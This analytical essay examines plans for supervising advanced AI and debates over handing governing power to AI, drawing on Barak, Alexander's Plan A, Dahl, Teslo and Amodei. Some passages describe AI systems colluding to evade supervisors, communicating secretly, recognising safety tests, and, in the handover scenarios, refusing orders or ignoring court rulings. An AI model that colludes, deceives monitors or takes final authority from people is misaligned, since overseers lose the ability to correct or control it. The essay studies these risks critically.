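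Barak's earlier essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) helps explain why he considers it possible. He regards safety as one of AI's capabilities, so he thinks progress in AI can also make it safer, though not automatically. He also doubts that methods with no sign of working on current models will work on future ones. By that standard, the automated researchers are a good sign for his plan, but Astra's monitorability is a bad one. A LessWrong comment on the essay adds that some detection would always be necessary if most AI systems were aligned but a few weren't.

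Aligned systems' lead over misaligned ones may only delay the danger. Suppose aligned systems are four times as capable, and both kinds double in capability every four months. If there is a fixed level of capability at which AI can endanger the world, misaligned systems will reach it eight months after aligned ones. If capability doubled once a year, the gap would be two years. Aligned systems could use that time to raise the level needed to cause harm, for instance by repairing software flaws before anyone exploits them. Protecting against a new disease would be harder, because factories need time to make a vaccine no matter how quickly an AI designs it.

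The plan therefore seems to need a cap on the rate of progress. thezvi considers Barak's post excellent of its kind, but thinks the plan amounts to gradually improving current alignment and monitoring methods and hoping for the best. He adds that even this would require a cap, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one. The lack of a good way to cap progress is the proposal's most important weakness, and Barak apparently concedes it.

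One difficulty is deciding what to measure. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it could show whether progress is speeding up, but not when supervisors start to miss dangerous behaviour. A regulator could instead tie the cap to oversight, and allow a more capable model only after supervisors had caught, say, 99.9 per cent of planted errors in the current one. But that test would leave out errors nobody had thought of, and it would have to bind every leading developer. The shared limit on capability in Plan A would also serve as a cap, if the US and China agreed to it.

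### Would rival systems expose one another?

Craig Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, would rather rely on a network of many AI systems that check one another's work. He puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent and thinks such a network could reduce it to below 0.01 per cent. In Shapira's *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, the host disputes this, partly over whether peaceful systems could survive alongside one seeking conquest.

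Such a large reduction would require the systems to make mostly independent mistakes, but the nine AI judges in Kohli's experiment were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

Systems may also have reasons to protect each other. Agents from two competing companies can both get more done if supervisors interfere less. They can share this interest without being conscious or hostile to people. Even Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, acknowledges that the agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated secretly. Debate has the same weakness. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's lies.

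A study by Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working toward a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. A regulator therefore can't assume a group of AI systems is safe just because it has tested each member separately. The study doesn't show that AI supervisors would collude with the systems they check, since its agents were supposed to cooperate.

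To break up collusion, the US Justice Department began in 1993 to guarantee leniency to the first company that confessed to a cartel before an investigation started. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. An AI regulator could similarly pay the operator of the first system that reports another's misconduct, and train AI supervisors to value such reports. It would have to insist on evidence that people can check, or the payments would encourage false accusations.

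Collusion should also be harder to maintain when developers replace models every few months, because a system that won't be around next year gains less from keeping a partner's secret. This advantage disappears if the system cares about its successors, or if all the systems reason alike and can predict each other's actions without communicating.

### Who supervises the supervisor?

A company that chooses the AI supervising its own system has the same conflict of interest as one that chooses its own auditor. It could pick a lenient model, or make the supervisor less sensitive when alarms delay a profitable service. If the supervisor is a copy of the model it supervises, the two will also share most of their flaws.

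A rival developer's AI would probably share fewer flaws with the system it checks than one from the same developer, and its owner would have a motive to find problems. But the rival might exaggerate them, and could learn trade secrets. A government could run the supervisor itself, but it would need a model nearly as capable as the one being supervised, and today only companies make those. A law could require developers to license their best models to the regulator, which would choose a supervisor from a different company and keep its settings and test questions secret from the operator.

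The regulator also has to be able to correct the supervisor. Once AI does most AI research, the supervised system might write much of the code that trains its supervisor. Someone outside the company would therefore need to approve changes to the supervisor, and the regulator should keep the previous version to test against the new one on the same cases. Evaluators embedded in the company could check that the supervisor is running. thezvi reports that OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators.

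Someone has to decide what happens when a supervising AI and the system it supervises disagree. If the supervising AI halts a port and the port's AI reports that the alarm is false, an official may be unable to tell which is right. Keeping the port closed is safer only if the country can manage without it, so an official with no backup capacity will be tempted to believe the port's AI and let the ships move.

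## Should people hand governing power to AI?

If people can't reliably supervise a superintelligent system, they could deliberately hand it final governing authority instead.

A city council hands over control of its traffic lights to an AI system only if it decides that the system will prevail whenever the two disagree. If the system runs the lights but the council can take them back, the council has only delegated a task. If the system recommends timings and an engineer sets them, the system is giving advice. If the council discovers that nobody can run the lights without the system, it has lost control by accident.

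The scale of a handover also matters. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers handovers by a company, a government, a coalition of governments and humanity as a whole. A company that let AI make all its decisions would still have to obey the law, but if humanity did the same, nobody would be left to overrule the AI.

Scott Alexander finds some kinds of handover plausible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* (2026), he distinguishes "handoverism" from "successionism", the belief that AI should take over even if it kills people or overrides their interests. Handoverists want what is good for people, and think people might be better off if well-aligned AI held power.

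### Guardians, from Plato to Yudkowsky

Plato argued in the *Republic* that philosophers should rule, because governing, like steering a ship, takes knowledge that few people have. He worried that these rulers would abuse their power, so he proposed barring them from owning land or money. In the *Laws*, he told a myth that is closer to rule by AI. The god Cronus saw that no human being could hold absolute power without becoming arrogant and unjust, so he put spirits of a higher kind in charge of cities, just as people put herdsmen, rather than oxen, in charge of oxen. Because cities no longer had such spirits to rule them, Plato recommended the rule of law.

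The political scientist Robert Dahl called this tradition guardianship and criticised it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He argued that governing takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that no expert can prove how much risk a country should accept in exchange for cheaper electricity. He also doubted that rulers with so much power would stay virtuous. People can use experts without giving up the final decision.

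An AI system might lack the appetites that corrupt human rulers, which would weaken Dahl's point about virtue. But governing well would still require knowing what people ought to value. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed an approach called coherent extrapolated volition to avoid this problem. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. For example, a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't would probably count as someone who wants to quit.

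Nobody knows whether people's extrapolated wishes would agree on much, and the answer may depend on how the AI extrapolates them. People also couldn't easily check the result, since they lack the extra knowledge and faster thinking that the extrapolation assumes. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the outcome and veto it. He later advised against having the first powerful AI act on extrapolated wishes, because he thought it should do a limited task.

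### From AI soldiers to "God"

Alexander sees the state as a service provider. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities would let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He describes five ways of handing power to AI, from weakest to strongest.

Alexander calls the weakest version "Kemalist AI". Once AI replaces the soldiers and workers who could refuse to help a would-be dictator, whoever commands the AI soldiers can seize power. Requiring the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs to all approve orders wouldn't stop them from conspiring to do so. Alexander would therefore align the military AI to democracy rather than to any official or group. People would still elect governments and change ordinary laws, but they couldn't make the army support a coup. He admits that this arrangement would be more permanent than today's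 reliance on human soldiers.

The name recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. It removed elected governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980, and after the 1960 coup the new rulers hanged the deposed prime minister, Adnan Menderes. An army loyal to democracy has to decide what democracy requires. If the AI soldiers mistook a lawful constitutional reform for a coup, voters might have no way to correct them.

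In "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. Alexander asks readers to imagine a candidate that can't lie, has no wants of its own and agrees with them more than any human candidate does. If the amendment changed nothing else, Congress could impeach the AI president, courts could block its orders, and voters could replace it after four years. But Alexander assumes the country already has AI soldiers. If they ran on the same model as the president, they would be a poor check on it.

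"Parliament of Angels" describes a system in which every citizen has an AI delegate trained on her political views. It negotiates with the other delegates and votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare. She can always override it and vote herself. That protects her from a delegate that misunderstands her, but not from a fault that all the delegates share. If the citizens' real preferences were 52 to 48 against a law, a bias that flipped the votes of one in 20 opposing delegates would pass it, and most citizens wouldn't know that they had anything to override.

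The strongest form of handing governing power to AI is "God". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander's suggestion that once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they could tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She thinks he prefers this version. Under this arrangement, people would have no veto unless the AI chose to give them one, and they could reverse nothing without its consent.

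### Government after 2040 in Plan A

*AI 2040* ends its scenario with a handover of power to AI. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, researchers use the pause in AI progress from 2035 to 2039 to learn how to train honest, altruistic systems and verify that they are safe. From 2040, governments relax the limits, and AI receives control of infrastructure and the military, provided it has passed the safety checks.

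In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that AI would take over the "sovereignty layer" of government and people would keep the "policy layer". A president would still make day-to-day decisions, but the AI that controlled the nuclear missiles would refuse if he tried to launch them for no reason or to stage a coup. People could therefore reverse a tax or a school reform but not the AI's refusal.

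The border between the layers is the weak point. Suppose a president sends troops into a city after a riot and calls it policing, but the AI judges it to be the start of a coup. A constitution could name a court to settle the question, but the AI would control the troops and could ignore the ruling, so it would have the final say over the limits of its own authority.

Countries would also have to agree on what the AI should value. Alexander expects that each country will either give its AI the country's own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AI systems would then settle conflicts through bargaining that people can't follow. He doesn't think the AI systems need to hurry toward superintelligence after the handover, and would let them take until 2100 if they asked for that long.

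Plan A accepts all this partly because of what people might do with obedient AI. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies race and manage to align their systems, a tiny group, or even one person, will control the world's only superintelligent AIs for some months. Anyone who fears that group more than the AI has a reason to prefer an AI that can refuse orders.

### Testing the case for handover

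The general argument for handover has four premises:

1. Superintelligence will come.
2. Those who keep people in charge will lose to those who don't.
3. People can establish that the AI is benevolent.
4. Good results would justify its rule.

An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handing power to AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that superintelligence could no longer be stopped and he saw no other option once it arrived. But people still decide whether to build it. Training takes enormous data centres, which governments can find and restrict, even if the diplomacy is difficult. Teslo, whom thezvi quotes, says some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they can't stop on their own. If she is right, they lack a rule that also binds their competitors.

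Competition pushes people to delegate to AI, but it doesn't require them to give up final authority. According to thezvi, the OpenAI employee roon argues that being "agi pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming, has been the best predictor of success for decades. But people remember the winners more easily than the companies that bet on AI and failed, and the winners still have human directors. If leaders halted everything for a full day to settle each of ten big questions a year, they would lose 2.7 per cent of their time, a much smaller handicap than having people review every order. In a war between automated armies, however, a day might be far too long. The claim that competition forces people to give up final authority is therefore strongest for weapons, which governments could limit by treaty.

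The third premise has the least evidence behind it. Alexander assumes his candidate is perfect. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes for models that cheat and lie to get high scores.

Good behaviour in tests proves little if a harmful system can recognise the tests. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has harmful goals, and that a benevolent system passes a test 99 per cent of the time. A pass lowers the chance that the system is harmful to about 2.5 per cent if a harmful system passes 10 per cent of the time, but only to about 19 per cent if a harmful system passes 95 per cent of the time. In the second case, passing each further test of that kind lowers the chance by less than one percentage point.

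*Introducing Plan A* describes a best case in which researchers replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it accepts correction. Such a proof wouldn't depend on how the system behaves in tests. But to prove that a system is benevolent, people would first have to write down what benevolence is, which raises Dahl's objection again. It should be easier to prove that a system accepts correction, and people would have less reason to make the handover final if the system did.

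People can see whether a city's streets are clean. But a government also has to decide whether clean streets matter more than smaller school classes, and people who disagree about that will disagree about whether it has governed well. Many people also value having a say for its own sake. Alexander makes the serious counterargument that bad politicians cause deaths, and that having had a vote is little comfort to someone who dies because of a foolish policy. This is a good reason to delegate a lot to AI, but a less convincing reason to give it final authority, because whoever has final authority also decides what counts as a good result.

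### Why waiting might be worth it

Even someone who accepts all four premises doesn't have to hand over power immediately. Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that a longer delay lowers the risk from AI but leaves more time for other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks the best delay is decades, not centuries.

Suppose that people who govern themselves face a 0.5 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster each year. Suppose also that the AI has a 20 per cent chance of hidden harmful goals today, and that research halves this every five years. If a benevolent AI would prevent all later disasters, the chance that things go well is as follows:

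| Years before handover | Chance of no disaster while waiting | Chance that the AI is benevolent | Chance that things go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 15 | 93% | 97.5% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 98.75% | 89% |
| 50 | 78% | almost 100% | 78% |

In this example, the best time to hand over power is after about 13 years. Handing it over immediately is a poor choice because it carries as much risk as 45 years of human government. But the example depends on the research succeeding and on people knowing that it has. It also leaves out the option of making human government safer, for instance with arms control. If people could cut the yearly risk to 0.05 per cent, waiting 50 years would carry a total risk of only about 2.5 per cent.

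### The argument in November 2026

Teslo published her criticism on 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She was struck that even the optimistic visions she heard there left so little for people to decide. She asks what democracy would mean under a godlike AI, at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, and how people would stay useful to one another. She also warns that people who build a technology aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects on society.

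OpenAI's Sam Altman said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he also questioned the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Wang believes AI can give everyone more agency, but probably only if the whole industry leaves its "default path".

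Three days later Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should one day surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. The version republished in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) relied largely on unnamed sources and also cited an Anthropic slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

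Dario Amodei called it absurd to attribute this view to him. In his reply, which thezvi quotes at length, he compares rule by AI to autocracy, whose advocates have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions. Even if that were true, he writes, people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination in exchange. He distinguishes governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he often wants AI to do more on its own. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. These companies compete with one another, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public a week earlier, so none of the executives is neutral.

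Amodei's public record mostly supports his denial. thezvi found it consistent with his other statements, but The Straits Times cites two awkward ones. In February he spoke of wanting AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", which fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. He wasn't necessarily endorsing that outcome, but the prediction is hard to reconcile with people staying in charge. His colleague Jan Leike has also disavowed the "silent consensus" that AI will sideline people.

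Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin by asking people whether to build such AI at all, and that Amodei has already made this decision for everyone. Anthropic once convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it trains Claude on, but the company decided how to use their answers. Amodei said in February that representative governments could have input into those principles, though not yet, because legislatures are too slow. This objection doesn't show that he secretly favours handing power to AI, but a sincere belief in democratic control won't help much if companies build systems that people can't control.

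### What the public wants

Neither Axios nor Teslo cites a survey, so their accounts don't show how many AI researchers favour handover. Dean Ball doesn't cite one for his claim of a silent consensus either. People who hold an unpopular view may also keep quiet about it.

In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would give some of their national parliament's seats to an AI. About 51 per cent of the Europeans were in favour, including 66 per cent in Spain, but 69 per cent of the British and 60 per cent of the Americans were against. With about 250 people per country, each national figure could be off by about six points. People may also have been expressing contempt for politicians more than trust in AI, and they answered before ChatGPT existed.

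A 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast development with little regulation. Neither poll included a question about permanently transferring final authority, and a voter might support giving an AI 50 seats in parliament because she expects to be able to take them back.

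### Is there a stable alternative?

thezvi dislikes handover but thinks its opponents have no better plan. As far as he can tell, every alternative either involves something worse or is so unstable that it would fall apart, unless people don't build superintelligence in the first place. He adds that most AI companies know handover is unpopular and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will work out the rest.

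Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, prefers many competing AI systems that check one another, because he considers concentrated power the greatest danger. He says he would change his mind if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction by itself. Many people who favour either handover or a ban believe this, so his plan is unlikely to persuade them. Another problem is that rival systems may make the same mistakes or find that they share interests.

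Other arrangements would give AI some governing power but let people limit it or take it back. For about three centuries, Romans could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency, and the dictators stepped down. Their soldiers were citizens with little reason to support a man who overstayed. But Julius Caesar's veterans depended on him for pay and land, and in 44 BC he became dictator for life. A time limit on an AI government would likewise work only if someone else controlled the weapons and the data centres when the term ended.

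People would also have to be able to take over governing again. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that a successful handover makes this harder, because keeping skilled people around then looks like a waste of money. After seven years, the freight network in the earlier example had too few people left to run it by hand. An AI mandate would therefore have to be shorter than that, or include periods in which people did the work themselves.

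Periodic renewal makes the AI's authority lapse unless people vote to extend it, but voters may not know enough to decide well. *rohinmshah s shortform* compares training an AI to hiring a worker who comes as ten thousand copies, each thinking 50 times faster than everyone else. In a four-year term, those copies would do two million years of thinking. Voters could judge whether their lives had improved, but not what the system had prepared for the next term. If ending the mandate would also shut down the ports, they would probably renew it whatever they thought of the AI.

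A human veto would still leave much of the power with whoever writes the proposals, as the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose people want to spend $100 million on ports, and spending falls to $60 million if they reject the plan. If they dislike overspending and underspending equally, they will accept anything up to $140 million, so a system aiming for higher spending can propose $139 million and get it. People can limit this power by demanding several options or making their own proposals. With a superintelligent system, they would still need to recognise when all the options were bad.

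A narrow protective role is the most likely to keep working despite a large gap in ability, provided that the AI can only refuse. For example, a system that must agree before anyone launches a nuclear missile doesn't need to command soldiers or be superintelligent, and people could test it on thousands of invented orders. If it refused wrongly, no missile would launch. That could still be a disaster if a rival knew about the flaw and attacked. Officials would therefore want a way to override the refusal, which a president planning a coup would also want.
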